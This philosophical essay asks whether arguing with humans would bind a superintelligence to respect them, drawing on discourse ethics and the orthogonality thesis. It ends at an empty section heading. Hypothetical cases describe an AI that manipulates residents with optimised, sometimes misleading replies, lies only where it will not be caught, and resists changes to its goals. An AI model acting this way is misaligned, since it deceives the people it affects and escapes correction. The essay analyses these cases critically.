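# Whether a superintelligence that argues with humans would be bound to respect them

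## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

Discourse ethics is the moral theory that the act of arguing commits people to certain moral norms. On this view, anyone who sincerely tries to settle by reasons alone whether a claim holds accepts the other participants as equals, whose questions, objections and refusals count as much as anyone's. Someone who denied them that standing while arguing with them would contradict themselves. Philosophers developed the theory for human conversation, but if it held for every rational being, it would also hold for artificial ones. It would then bear on a common worry about advanced AI, that a very capable system might treat humans as mere material.

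Suppose a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, has more computing capacity as its final goal. It wants to build data centres in a valley where 10,000 people live. Before it builds anything, it debates with the residents whether it may take the valley, giving its reasons and answering their objections. Does the debate give the residents any protection that they would lack if the system had never spoken to them? Protection here means respect. The system would have to treat the residents, in action and not only in debate, as beings whose interests and refusals limit what it may do to them. The case leaves open whether the system needs their help or consent for anything.

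### Which agents are possible

The standard reason for doubting that the residents are any safer is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012), the philosopher who named the thesis, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". In principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" could go together with "more or less any final goal". In his deliberately odd examples, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever.

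Bostrom allows a few weak exceptions. A very dim system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong goes further in *General Purpose Intelligence*, conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He defends a narrower version: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. A goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down fails the first condition, and a wish to be much less efficient fails the second. The goal in the valley case seems to meet both conditions, because it is short to state and concerns hardware, even if more hardware would also make the system cleverer.

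Both versions are about which agents could exist, not which ones people will build. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, such as respecting humans. Armstrong points out that the first advanced systems will come from particular teams with particular methods and aims, so for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom also thinks a pi-calculator would probably be easier to build than a system that values human welfare, but that is a separate claim about engineering, and one could reject it and still accept the thesis.

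Because the thesis is about possibility, a proof that no superintelligence could fail to respect humans would refute it, but a long record of courteous machines would not. Armstrong wrote partly to draw out such proofs. In the online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he described his target as the instinct that "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality", and he hoped to force people who share it to give positive arguments. The argument from debate is one such argument. Armstrong mentions a related one from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, whose *Reason and Morality* (1978) argues that every agent must act in accordance with other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Gewirth starts from acting and discourse ethics starts from arguing, but both try to derive a moral norm from consistency alone.

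Armstrong describes a construction that anyone who denies the thesis has to rule out. Suppose that someone could build an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including the likely results of different decisions, and could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal at all. The human-level AI would ask what each available action would lead to and pick the one that served its goal best, so the two together would be a superintelligence with that goal. In the valley, the human-level AI could ask the oracle how much computing capacity would follow from clearing the land, bargaining or building elsewhere, and what to tell the residents. To rule out such a pair, a critic has to explain why nobody could build the oracle or why connecting the two would fail. The construction makes it hard to believe that the pair could not exist, but it does not show that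 the pair would be consistent or would argue in earnest.

Much depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers include norms in its meaning. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit: a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand, since the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, there might be moral facts that every fully rational agent grasps and acts on, but a system might plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them.

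*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a critical reconstruction of the paper, calls this move "a dubious definitional game". It argues that if Parfit's example works at all, it works because somebody very good at predicting and planning could not stay indifferent to his own future Tuesdays. This is a fair complaint about how Bostrom defends the thesis, but it helps the residents less. A system that can plan the seizure of a valley is dangerous to them whether or not it counts as rational, so a proof about rational beings helps them only if it also covers skilled planners.

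### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. In the valley case, computing capacity is the final goal and the land is instrumental. A system whose only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would also have a use for the valley, because computing capacity is useful for almost anything. Bostrom lists acquiring resources, including computing, among the instrumental goals that agents with very different final goals are likely to share.

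Respect for the residents can be an instrumental goal or a final one. If the system leaves their houses standing only because angry neighbours might cut its cables, its respect is instrumental, and it has no reason to continue once the cables are out of reach. Armstrong remarks that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating when cooperation no longer served its purpose. Bostrom's pi-calculator cooperates with humans only until it expects to get more digits by destroying them. If the system values respect for its own sake, computing capacity is no longer its only final goal, and it is a different agent from the one in the example.

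The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals, so it would hold even if every superintelligence had good instrumental reasons to be polite to humans. Nor can we tell from the effort a system puts into a debate whether its goal there is final or instrumental. Armstrong gives the example of a person with a gun to their head, who may work hard on the smallest details of what the gunman wants while their own final goal is to avoid being shot. A superintelligence could put the same care into answering 10,000 people for instrumental reasons.

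Bostrom gives a general reason to expect the system to resist having its final goals changed by a long debate. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. He also describes exceptions, such as an agent that makes honouring its promises a final goal so that others will deal with it.

### Contradicting oneself by speaking

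"Snow is white and not white" is a logical contradiction, so it is false regardless of who says it or whether anyone does. "I do not exist" is a performative contradiction, which is a clash between what a speaker asserts and what the act of asserting it presupposes. The idea that a particular person does not exist is consistent, and it was once true of every living person. But nobody can truthfully say it of themselves, because a speaker has to exist in order to speak.

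The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used the idea of performative contradiction in 1962 to interpret Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". *Performativa motsägelser* (Johansson 2025), a short Swedish introduction to the concept, distinguishes performative from logical contradictions by changing the sentence from the first person to the third. "I have forgotten all my English" is absurd when someone says it in English, but "She has forgotten all her English" may well be true. A logical contradiction remains a contradiction after the change, so "She is taller than herself" is as contradictory as "I am taller than myself".

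Philosophers have built moral theories on what arguing presupposes. The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel held that whoever argues has already accepted all actual and possible partners in argument as free and equal. The social theorist Jürgen Habermas tied the validity of a norm to whether everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discourse. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a libertarian economist, maintains in an essay on Mises Wire that argument can justify only the libertarian ethic of private property, because arguing presupposes that ethic. Similar starting points have led to quite different norms, which is a reason to look closely at the step from the act of arguing to whatever it supposedly presupposes.

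That step needs a further premise, even in the simplest case. Mitton (1972), in *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"*, imagines a millionaire who tape-records his will, beginning "Now that I do not exist". When the tape is played after his funeral, the sentence seems true. One can restore the contradiction by insisting that people assert things only at the moment they speak. But then, Mitton argues, the listener is plainly inferring from a general truth, that whoever asserts something exists. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but many would dispute the corresponding premise for the valley, that whoever argues accepts the equal standing of those they argue with.

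The contradiction in the valley case is also less plain than the one in "I do not exist", because it would lie between what the system says and what it does. The system might tell the residents that their objections count for nothing, while all it does is invite objections and answer them. Johansson describes similar contradictions. For example, a philosopher argues that nobody has free will, yet wants the listener to give up the belief voluntarily and would be horrified at using bribes or hypnosis. Either the philosopher has overlooked the contradiction or never seriously meant to win the listener's free agreement. Johansson usually finds the first explanation more likely. For a machine that would readily use bribes or hypnosis, the second seems at least as plausible.

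It is also unclear how much a performative contradiction proves. When someone says "I do not exist", the act of speaking guarantees that the statement is false. When the system tells the residents that they have no standing, its act shows at most that it has been assuming they do, and that assumption could be false. Apel and Habermas disagreed about this. Johansson reports that Apel thought anyone who commits a performative contradiction has demonstrably asserted something false, while Habermas treated the contradiction as a reason to look for a mistake somewhere in the speaker's wider philosophy. Kettner, in *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, calls such a contradiction a predicament that "rational evaluators like us" would want to avoid. A superintelligence might not be an evaluator like us, in which case it may not want to avoid the predicament.

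### Four senses of "bound"

If the system had debated with the residents, would it be bound to respect them? The word can mean at least four things.

- *Committed*: the system cannot deny the norm without inconsistency, whether or not anything moves it to follow the norm.
- *Open to blame*: others could rightly hold the system responsible for wronging the residents if it took the valley.
- *Moved*: the norm gives the system some motive to leave the valley alone, though other motives may be stronger.
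- *Predictable*: someone who knew enough about the system could forecast that it will leave the valley alone, for whatever reason.

A person can be committed to doing something, and even have some motive to do it, without being likely to do it. For example, someone who borrows money from a friend, admits the debt and never pays is committed to repaying and open to blame for not doing so. They may occasionally feel a slight motive to repay, but their friend can still predict quite confidently that they won't.

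Commitment and blame can also occur without each other. Nobody would blame a landslide for destroying the valley. For Kettner, moral responsibility is more than an agent's causal role in an outcome. It requires taking seriously how one's conduct affects others for good or ill, and people who cannot respect moral norms may not count as trustworthy moral agents. A superintelligence might reason well enough to contradict itself and still be a poor candidate for blame. Conversely, it might deserve blame for taking the valley even if it had never argued with anyone.

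Only the sense of "bound" that means being moved bears directly on the orthogonality thesis. If a superintelligence could want nothing but computing capacity, contradict itself in front of 10,000 people and carry on building, then high intelligence can be combined with that final goal. The thesis would be unaffected, however firmly the system was committed and however much blame it deserved. Refuting it would require showing that high intelligence always brings a motive of respect that is not merely instrumental. Showing this for systems that argue with humans would not be enough, since one that never argued could still have any goal. A weak motive would also do little to refute the thesis, because, as Bostrom observes, the thesis needs only the possibility of other desires strong enough to override that motive. Whether moral insight moves an agent at all is itself an old dispute.

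Safety depends first on prediction. Bostrom lists three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will want: its designers may have succeeded in giving it a stable goal, it may have inherited its motives from a copied human mind, or its situation may give it instrumental reasons that almost any agent would share. None of these requires that arguing commit the system to anything. A motive of respect would be a particularly good ground for prediction, because it would keep protecting the residents in circumstances nobody had foreseen. Commitment would help them if the system also minded being inconsistent, and blame would help if someone could impose a penalty the system wanted to avoid. The residents could also be safe from a system with no commitments to them, for example if their valley flooded every spring and the system preferred to buy dry land elsewhere.

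## Setting out the argument from debate to respect

Getting from a debate with the valley's residents to respect for them takes several steps, and one could accept some of them while rejecting others. Written out for a superintelligence, the argument has five premises:

1. Earnest argument presupposes the equal standing of one's partners.
2. The system's arguing with humans is earnest.
3. The system cannot do without such argument.
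4. Equal standing governs conduct outside the debate.
5. A rational system acts on what it is committed to.

The conclusion is that the system would respect humans. Earnest argument here means trying to settle whether a claim holds using only reasons.

In the valley case, premises 1 and 2 would commit the system to the equal standing of the 10,000 residents while it debates with them. Premise 4 extends that commitment from the debate to the building work. Even then, the system might acknowledge the commitment and never act on it, so the argument also needs premise 5. Premise 3 addresses the possibility that a superintelligence does not argue with humans at all, or stops doing so. The system in the example has chosen to debate, but another might never start, and this one might break off once talking became burdensome. A system that could not do without earnest argument could do neither.

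The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, and that the premises are independent, should think there is only about a one in three chance that all five are true.

### Who has made the argument

A limited search found no published author who applies Apel's, Habermas's or Hoppe's argument to a superintelligence by name. The five premises are therefore a reconstruction, as are the applications to the valley and most of the replies to them.

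Some of the premises have precedents in philosophy about humans. Premise 1 is close to what Apel held about people. He also defended a version of premise 4, because he thought anyone who argues seriously has accepted argument as the way to settle disputed claims in every area of life. Premise 3 has a precedent in Habermas's case against the moral sceptic. As Epoché Magazine's *On The Validity of Normative Life* (2023) summarises it, the sceptic could escape only by opting out of the normative life that humans share, which is virtually impossible. A machine may never have shared that life, so premise 3 needs a new defence. Apel hardly had to consider premise 2, because he was writing for people already asking in earnest whether any ethics binds them. He did not assert premise 5. He treated whether a norm is valid and whether people decide to observe it as separate questions.

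Other writers have addressed related questions. *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (2019) discusses what machines owe humans and what humans owe superintelligent machines. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) discusses an objection by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon to the scenario in which a superintelligence turns the whole world into paperclips. They argue that such a catastrophe would take only instrumental intelligence, but that a superintelligence by definition exceeds humans in virtually every domain. It could therefore also reason about goals and ethics, which they think would be enough to prevent the catastrophe.

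Their argument relies on a system's ability to reason about ethics, but a system could have that ability and never use it, or use it and remain unmoved. The argument from debate relies on the act of arguing. It is more ambitious because it is supposed to show that the system is inconsistent as soon as it tries to justify itself to anyone.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also connects argument with values, but through training. Language models pick up the values implicit in human argumentation by learning to imitate it. Their training also favours answers that satisfy users, which usually have to be both correct and ethically acceptable. The paper concludes that the supposed independence of knowledge and values does not apply to these models. This would be useful evidence about how a system trained in that way will behave by default. It does not bear on the orthogonality thesis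 as Bostrom and Armstrong state it, which concerns what agents could exist. It also does not show that a system would contradict itself by acting on other values.

### Apel's case for equal standing

People who try to prove a basic moral principle face an old trilemma. They can support each principle with another without end, assume what they set out to prove, or stop at an axiom without justifying it. Apel discusses the problem in an essay in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy*, edited by Benhabib and Dallmayr (1990). He accepts that no ordinary deduction escapes it, but he rejects the assumption that justifying something always means deriving it from something else. One can also ask what people cannot deny while they are arguing.

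He gives three examples of assertions that clash with the act of making them. One speaker asserts as true that he does not exist. Another asserts as true that nobody can in principle expect a consensus about what he is asserting. A third asserts as true that he has no obligation, even in principle, to recognise all possible members of an unlimited community of argument as having equal rights.

The assertion about existence is plainly self-defeating, but the other two need explanation. Apel thinks that to claim something is true is to claim it is valid for everyone. Kettner (2017), in *Argumentative Discourse*, illustrates this with the shape of the earth and the wrongness of killing innocent people. If we think we are right about either, it would be odd to think we are right only for ourselves. We assume that others could share our reasons, so a speaker who adds that agreement is impossible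 even in principle takes back part of his claim. Apel then argues that if a truth claim is open to everyone who could examine it, the speaker cannot exclude any of them in advance.

Suppose the system tells the residents, "It is true that I may take this valley." On Apel's account, it has offered them a claim that should survive their scrutiny as well as its own. If it then says their objections don't count, it is no longer offering them such a claim.

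Apel calls the community of argument "unlimited" because a small group can easily reach agreement at the expense of outsiders. His example is a mafia whose rival factions agree to let the drug trade run undisturbed. They have bargained successfully but justified nothing, because they left out other people the trade affects. Similarly, the system might agree with a regional government to divide the income from the data centres without ever inviting the residents to take part. Apel would not count that agreement as a justification for taking the valley.

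His principle also covers people who say nothing in the debate. Schubert Ogden, an American theologian, quotes him as saying that "All beings who are capable of linguistic communication must be recognized as persons", since they are potential participants in a discussion. A resident who stayed at home would have the same standing as one who spoke for an hour, and presumably the superintelligence would too. The residents' babies are a harder case because they cannot yet use language, and their animals never will, so someone else would have to speak for them.

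### Why Apel welcomes the circle

An obvious objection is that Apel's argument is circular, since he uses argument to establish the norms of argument. He agrees that any logical proof of his principle would be circular, because anyone who gives a proof is already arguing and so has already accepted the principle. But he takes this circularity as a sign that the principle is unavoidable. Kettner's other article, *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, explains that by Apel's standard, a claim has an ultimate justification if arguing for its negation involves a performative contradiction and if any attempt to deduce it begs the question.

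This has some merit. Any proof of the law of non-contradiction would also have to rely on that law, and few people doubt the law for that reason. But circularity alone proves very little. Someone who can defend a holy book only by quoting from it is also arguing in a circle, yet an outsider can deny the book's authority without contradiction, which can't be done with the law. Apel's case therefore depends entirely on whether denying equal rights is self-defeating.

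Another objection to Apel's method, which the philosopher Barry Stroud raised against arguments of this kind, is that an assumption people cannot avoid may still be false. Kettner replies on Apel's behalf that people construct rational validity by arguing. If nobody can doubt a norm without acknowledging it, he sees no difference between the norm being valid for us and it being valid. Anyone who thinks that truth is independent of our arguments will find this unconvincing. Premise 1 does not depend on who is right, because a system is committed to whatever it has to accept in order to argue, true or not. The possibility of error matters more for premise 3, because a system that came to regard equal standing as a useful fiction would have a reason to ask whether it could stop arguing.

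In *The Philosophy of Jürgen Habermas*, Steinhoff (2009) considers Apel's ultimate justification untenable. He also reports that Apel and his students understand the norms of discourse as directly moral. Habermas borrows much of Apel's method but rejects that view, and he does not seek an ultimate justification.

### The rules that Habermas takes from Alexy

Habermas is more specific than Apel about what arguers accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes three levels of rules. There are rules of logic and consistent meaning. There are rules of sincerity and accountability, under which speakers assert only what they believe and either give reasons on request or explain why they will not. And there are rules that protect the discussion from coercion and inequality. For this last group he borrows a list from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

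- Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
- Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
- Nobody may use coercion, inside or outside the discussion, to stop a speaker from exercising these rights.

Habermas finds such rules by looking for performative contradictions. Suppose the system cut off the microphone of every resident who objected, then announced that the debate had shown its plan to be right. The objections would have stopped, but the system could not claim that the debate had shown anything, because reasons had not decided the outcome. This contradiction reveals a rule that the system relied on when it appealed to the debate.

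For Habermas, this test identifies the rules but does not justify them, and no substantive moral norms follow directly from the rules. If the system kept to them, the residents would get a hearing without threats. They could ask about noise and cooling water. A woman who wants to stay because her parents are buried in the valley could say so under the rule about desires and needs, and the system could not dismiss her reason as irrelevant. But that rule does not require anyone to give her what she wants.

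The exact wording matters more for a superintelligence than for a human chairman. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* quotes a later formulation in which Habermas requires only "that nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded". People are bad at predicting who will have something useful to say, so among humans the two wordings probably have much the same effect. A superintelligence might be able to predict nearly everything the residents would say and conclude that most of them had nothing to add. It could then exclude them under the later wording but not under Alexy's, which requires only that they be able to speak and act. But the later wording is easier to defend as something that a search for the truth requires.

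### Hoppe's different result

Hoppe starts from the same act and derives property rights from it. In outline, he argues that people need their bodies to argue, so whoever argues with others accepts that each of them has an exclusive right to control his or her own body, which Hoppe calls self-ownership. Someone who argued that other people do not own themselves would contradict what he accepted by arguing with them. Hoppe extends the right to land and goods that people were the first to use, on the grounds that nobody could survive to argue without such things.

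If this worked, it would serve the valley's landowners very well. The system would have to buy their houses or leave them alone, even if everybody else in a debate agreed on the data centres. Tenants would be worse off than landowners, because they own little beyond their bodies. Nobody would have a right to be heard about what the system built on land it bought next door.

But to argue, a person needs to be able to use a body, which doesn't require owning it. In the valley case, the system argues using chips that might belong to a company, and its arguing doesn't imply that it owns them. During the debate, the residents need enough control over their bodies to listen, think and speak. The system can let them have that control for an afternoon without accepting that they have a permanent right to it.

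Hoppe's result also poses a problem for Apel. Apel holds that arguing commits people to requiring that norms have the agreement of everyone they affect, while Hoppe holds that it commits them to property rights that no agreement among others may override. At least one of them must have attributed to arguing a commitment it does not carry.

### Equal rights or only the ability to follow reasons

Someone who gives you reasons and waits for your reply treats you as able to follow the reasons and answer them. It would be very hard to argue in earnest with people while denying that they can do this. Apel's example goes further, since his speaker contradicts himself by denying that others have equal rights.

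In ancient Rome, wealthy families often kept educated Greek slaves as tutors. Suppose a slave-owner argues with his tutor about a geometrical proof. He listens, sees that the tutor has found a mistake, and gives up the proof. The next day he sells the tutor. The sale is monstrous, but it is hard to find a contradiction between it and the argument about geometry. He treated the tutor as someone whose objections could be right, and this seems to be all that the argument required.

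Apel could answer that geometry is too easy a subject. If the two men had been arguing about whether the owner may sell the tutor, the owner could not have dismissed the tutor's objections. This is a good answer, and it applies to the valley, where the debate is about whether the system may take the residents' homes. The system could not argue about that in earnest and also declare the residents' objections irrelevant because they came from humans. If an objection could fail because of who raised it, reasons alone would not be settling the question.

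The system must therefore judge the residents' objections on their merits. This is a kind of equality, but equal rights would include much more, such as a right to take part for as long as one likes or to keep one's home. The system can deny that the residents have a right to stay and still weigh every objection to that denial. If it met an objection it could not answer, it would have to stop claiming that it may take the valley, but it would not have conceded that the residents had a right to its attention.

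A system could follow every one of Alexy's rules, and mean its arguments seriously, without supposing that the residents have any rights. Suppose it debates with them only to check whether its claim to the valley is sound, as an author sends a manuscript to a hostile reviewer. It lets everyone speak because anyone might notice a mistake, and it avoids threats because frightened people keep their best objections to themselves. Once the residents have no new objections, it no longer has these reasons to listen to them.

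This looks like a counterexample to premise 1 if equal standing includes rights. Apel could reply that such a system is using the residents as instruments, not arguing with them. But then he is asking for more than a wish to settle by reasons alone whether a claim holds. He is also asking for a particular attitude towards the other people in the debate, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Seyla Benhabib, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to discourse ethics, drew a similar lesson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she proposed supporting Habermas's principle with additional moral premises of "universal respect" and "egalitarian reciprocity". Humans may well accept those premises, but a system that didn't already accept them would not come to do so by arguing.

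### What Kettner's reconstruction can save

Kettner tries to strengthen Apel's case by asking what argument is for. Some practices have an aim that nobody could drop without spoiling the practice. He proposes that the aim of argument is to reach a consensus, responsive to reasons, about the merits of claims the participants disagree on. If someone disputed this, we would have to ask for their reasons and try to settle the matter with them, so we would be pursuing the same aim.

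He then tests possible presuppositions by removing them one at a time and seeing whether the practice still makes sense. One is the rule that participants should take each other exactly as seriously, as judges of reasons, as they take themselves. Without it, they could remove any conflict of reasons by discounting whoever had raised it. They could then no longer see themselves as jointly working out which reasons are better, so the rule has to stay. Similarly, he finds that the debate must remain open to new people, occasions and reasons, because closing it for good would itself need a justification, which somebody could question.

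Kettner also describes three performative contradictions. One speaker claims that people may assert whatever serves their interests. If that were valid, everyone could affirm or deny anything at will, and trying to convince anyone of anything, including this claim, would be pointless. A second says that judging reasons is subjective and arbitrary, so no reason could count in favour of his saying so. A third declares that argument is nothing but a power game, and then has difficulty answering anyone who asks why they should believe him.

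These examples are more convincing than Apel's example about equal rights. But the three speakers deny only that reasons can serve their purpose in an argument, not that the other participants have rights. A superintelligence could therefore agree with Kettner about all three and still argue to the residents that they have no right to the valley.

Kettner's equal footing would still require the system to treat the residents as judges of its reasons, not just as a source of useful objections. Being cleverer would not entitle it to ignore them. Kettner allows experts to restrict a discussion to their peers, but only for reasons that the people they leave out could accept. The residents might accept that the system should calculate the load on the dam without them, but it is hard to imagine what expertise would disqualify them from judging whether they should lose their homes.

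His account does not give them a veto, because he thinks a rational consensus does not require unanimity. People who fail to agree may still turn brute disagreement into "reflective disagreement", in which they have exchanged reasons and understand why they differ, and he thinks a consensus on this can be fully rational. He also grants that the morality within argument is too thin to match common-sense morality. Extending it to the rest of life is a moral stance that nobody has to take just because they argue, which is a reason to doubt premise 4.

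Another difficulty arises only when one participant is vastly more capable than the others. Kettner thinks that participants must credit each other with at least the general rational capacities they believe full participation requires. A superintelligence might see human reasoning as we see a bright six-year-old's. We give six-year-olds reasons and sometimes learn from their answers, but we don't usually think we are deciding with them, as equals, where the family should live. A system that saw humans this way would not contradict itself by talking to the residents, because by Kettner's definition it would not be arguing with them in the full sense.

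If earnest argument requires only that reasons settle the question, a superintelligence could plausibly engage in it, but premise 1 then yields little more than a fair hearing for objections. If it also requires the participants to regard one another as equals, premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but premise 2 is much harder to establish. A defender of the argument must use the same meaning of "earnest argument" in both premises.

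The versions of premise 1 would protect the residents in different ways:

| Version | What the system accepts by arguing | What the residents would get |
|---|---|---|
| Apel | Equal rights for every possible partner in argument | A say for everyone affected, including those who are absent |
| Habermas, with Alexy's rules | Open access, free questioning and no coercion | A hearing without threats, but no moral norm directly |
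| Hoppe | Each person's ownership of their body and of what they first put to use | Safety for their bodies, and for land and houses if his extension holds |
| Kettner | Equal footing as judges of reasons, in a debate that stays open | Reasons addressed to their judgement, and the chance to reopen the question |
| Minimal version | The others' ability to follow and answer reasons | Attention to their objections while these might reveal a mistake |

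The minimal version is the safest, because it is hard to see how anyone could argue without it. Kettner's is the most that a defender can reasonably claim, and only for systems that share the aim he describes. But a system could fully satisfy Kettner's version and still want the valley. It could listen to all 10,000 residents, change its plans for the dam after a farmer pointed out an error, and agree with them on an accurate record of why they still disagreed. If it then sent in the bulldozers, it would have broken no rule of the debate. Showing that it had acted inconsistently would require premise 4.

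## Checking whether the system argues in earnest or only to get its way

A system that redesigns its dam because a farmer has spotted an error is arguing in earnest, at least about the dam. Premise 2 requires that it also argue in earnest about taking the valley. Those who worry about AI risk can reply that a capable system might argue only to get its way.

Suppose the residents are going to vote on the data centres, and the system wants a majority to vote yes. Whenever a resident writes to it, it drafts a dozen answers, predicts how far each would move her towards voting yes, and sends the one with the highest score. Many of its answers are true and well reasoned, because such answers often persuade people. But if she asks whether her street will flood, and a misleading answer scores higher than the honest one, it sends the misleading answer. It uses her objections only to work out what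 to say next.

A system doesn't have to be superintelligent to argue only to get its way. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a language model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In new conversations, a second model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the program sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most.

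This is strategic speech, even when every sentence in it is true. Premise 1 covers only earnest argument, so the system could accept that premise and talk to the residents without thereby taking on any commitment to them.

### Communicative and strategic action

Habermas thought that strategic speech depends on honest speech. He distinguished communicative action, in which people coordinate their plans by reaching an understanding, from strategic action, in which a person influences others to achieve his own ends, often by talking to them. In communicative action, each speaker implicitly guarantees that she could give good reasons for what she says, and each hearer is free to answer yes or no. The system in the valley acts strategically while giving the residents the impression that it wants to reach an understanding.

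On Habermas's account, a speaker makes three claims with every utterance, and a hearer can reject any of them. Suppose a man on the bank of a frozen pond calls out to some skaters, "The ice is thin." They can reject his claim to truth by answering that the ice is thick, his claim to rightness by answering that he has no business ordering them about, or his claim to sincerity by answering that he doesn't believe what he said and only wants the pond to himself.

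If the man only wants the pond, he is warning the skaters in order to clear the ice. In terms Habermas borrows from the British philosopher J. L. Austin, warning the skaters is an illocutionary aim, which the man achieves in speaking, and clearing the ice is a perlocutionary aim, which he achieves through the warning's effect on them. His trick works only if the skaters recognise a warning and think he means it, whereas honest warnings do not depend on tricks in the same way. Habermas concludes that speech aimed at understanding is the "original mode of language use" and that strategic speech is "parasitic" on it. In the valley, a misleading answer about floods reassures the resident only because she thinks it is meant to inform her.

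### Whether understanding comes first

Most commentators think Habermas failed to prove this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One problem is that he ties illocutionary aims to communicative action and perlocutionary aims to strategic action from the start, so he builds much of his conclusion into his terms.

Steinhoff, who also rejects Apel's ultimate justification, thinks Habermas has the relation between strategic and communicative action backwards, and that communicative action is one kind of strategic action. He argues that every action aims at some goal, and that wanting to be understood is a goal like any other. Habermas defines strategic action only as the pursuit of goals in the light of what other people will decide, and adds further conditions to get communicative action. Just as an elephant that seeks consensus is still an elephant, Steinhoff says, an action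 that meets the further conditions still meets the original ones.

He also denies that the distinction separates decent people from ruthless ones. In one of his examples, a camp commander tells ten prisoners that he will kill five of them unless they choose one to die. A prisoner persuades the others to choose him by pretending that he is already dying. The prisoner acts strategically, but nobody would call him selfish. But two brothers are acting communicatively if they are completely honest with each other in agreeing to beat their sleeping aunt to death.

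Premise 2 can still hold despite this objection. Steinhoff discusses a case from Andreas Dorschel, another critic of Habermas, in which people are trying to find out whether an assertion is true. They cannot reasonably settle the matter by pointing out that a negative answer would benefit them more. Dorschel thinks this shows a kind of rationality beyond choosing means to ends, while Steinhoff thinks it is just good advice for anyone who wants the truth. If Steinhoff is right, earnest argument and strategic speech still differ because the speakers have different goals, and premise 2 requires no deeper difference. But then neither language nor reason gives a speaker the goal of finding the truth. Whether the system wants to know if it may take the valley depends on the particular system, and a final goal of more computing capacity gives us little reason to expect that it does.

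According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Joseph Heath defends part of Habermas's view by arguing that instrumental and strategic action cannot explain how people use language at all. This would support the idea that both kinds of action presuppose communicative action. To get a sense of why, one can imagine a town where people choose their words only for their effects, and everybody knows it. When someone shouts "Flood!", the neighbours learn that he wants them to run, but they have no reason to believe there is a flood unless they know that his interests match theirs. A child could hardly learn the word, because she would hear it as often when there was no flood as when there was one.

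However, Heath's defence would give the residents little. He thinks that, of the three claims, only truth may belong to the meaning of what people say. One can understand "You ought to leave the valley" without knowing what would justify it. If he is right, a deceiver depends only on people generally telling the truth, which they could do without regarding one another as equals.

### What a deceiver owes to honest speakers

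Someone who rides the tram without a ticket depends on other passengers paying, since there would be no tram if nobody paid. But he does not contradict himself by not paying, because he only needs enough of the others to pay. The parasitism thesis seems to have the same limit. It shows that the practice of speaking needs many honest speakers, but not that any particular speaker must be honest.

The system speaks to far more people than the passenger does. A person who lies to a neighbour barely affects how much people trust what they hear, but a system holding 10,000 conversations at once might account for much of what the residents read that month. If they caught it lying often, they would soon stop believing it. It therefore has a reason to lie rarely, and perhaps to tell no lies that anyone could check before the vote. This reason is purely instrumental and does not protect the residents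 from lies that nobody will discover in time.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) offers a way to move from the general practice of conversation to the individual speaker. Almotahari follows the British philosopher Paul Grice in treating conversation as a cooperative activity, and he accepts that uncooperative speech is possible only where speakers regularly cooperate. Cooperative speakers have what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of what their partner wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, a participant who benefits from this attitude without returning it is "mooching".

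This describes the system well. The resident wants to know whether her street will flood, and she answers the system's questions honestly. The system uses her answers to choose the reply most likely to win her vote. Almotahari's account explains why we would blame it. But he derives the fault from the moral premise that people presumptively ought not to mooch. A system that rejected this premise could admit to mooching and continue without inconsistency.

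He also notes a similarity to Kant's discussion of false promises. Kant argued that no one could will that everyone in difficulty make promises they did not intend to keep, because promising would then become impossible. The system's way of speaking fails the same test, since it would be useless if everyone spoke that way. But the test binds only those who already think they should act on principles that everyone could follow.

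A defender of premise 2 might say that commitments do not depend on sincerity. A man who borrows a bicycle and promises to return it has made a promise even if he doesn't intend to keep it. Similarly, if the system opens the debate by announcing that the better reasons will decide, it has made a commitment, whatever it privately wants. This seems right, and it would entitle the residents to hold the system to its word. But it doesn't show that the system is inconsistent. The man is lying, but he can consistently believe both that he has promised and that he will not keep the promise. The system, too, could be open to blame for breaking the rules of a debate without ever having accepted those rules itself.

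### Whether arguing has a purpose of its own

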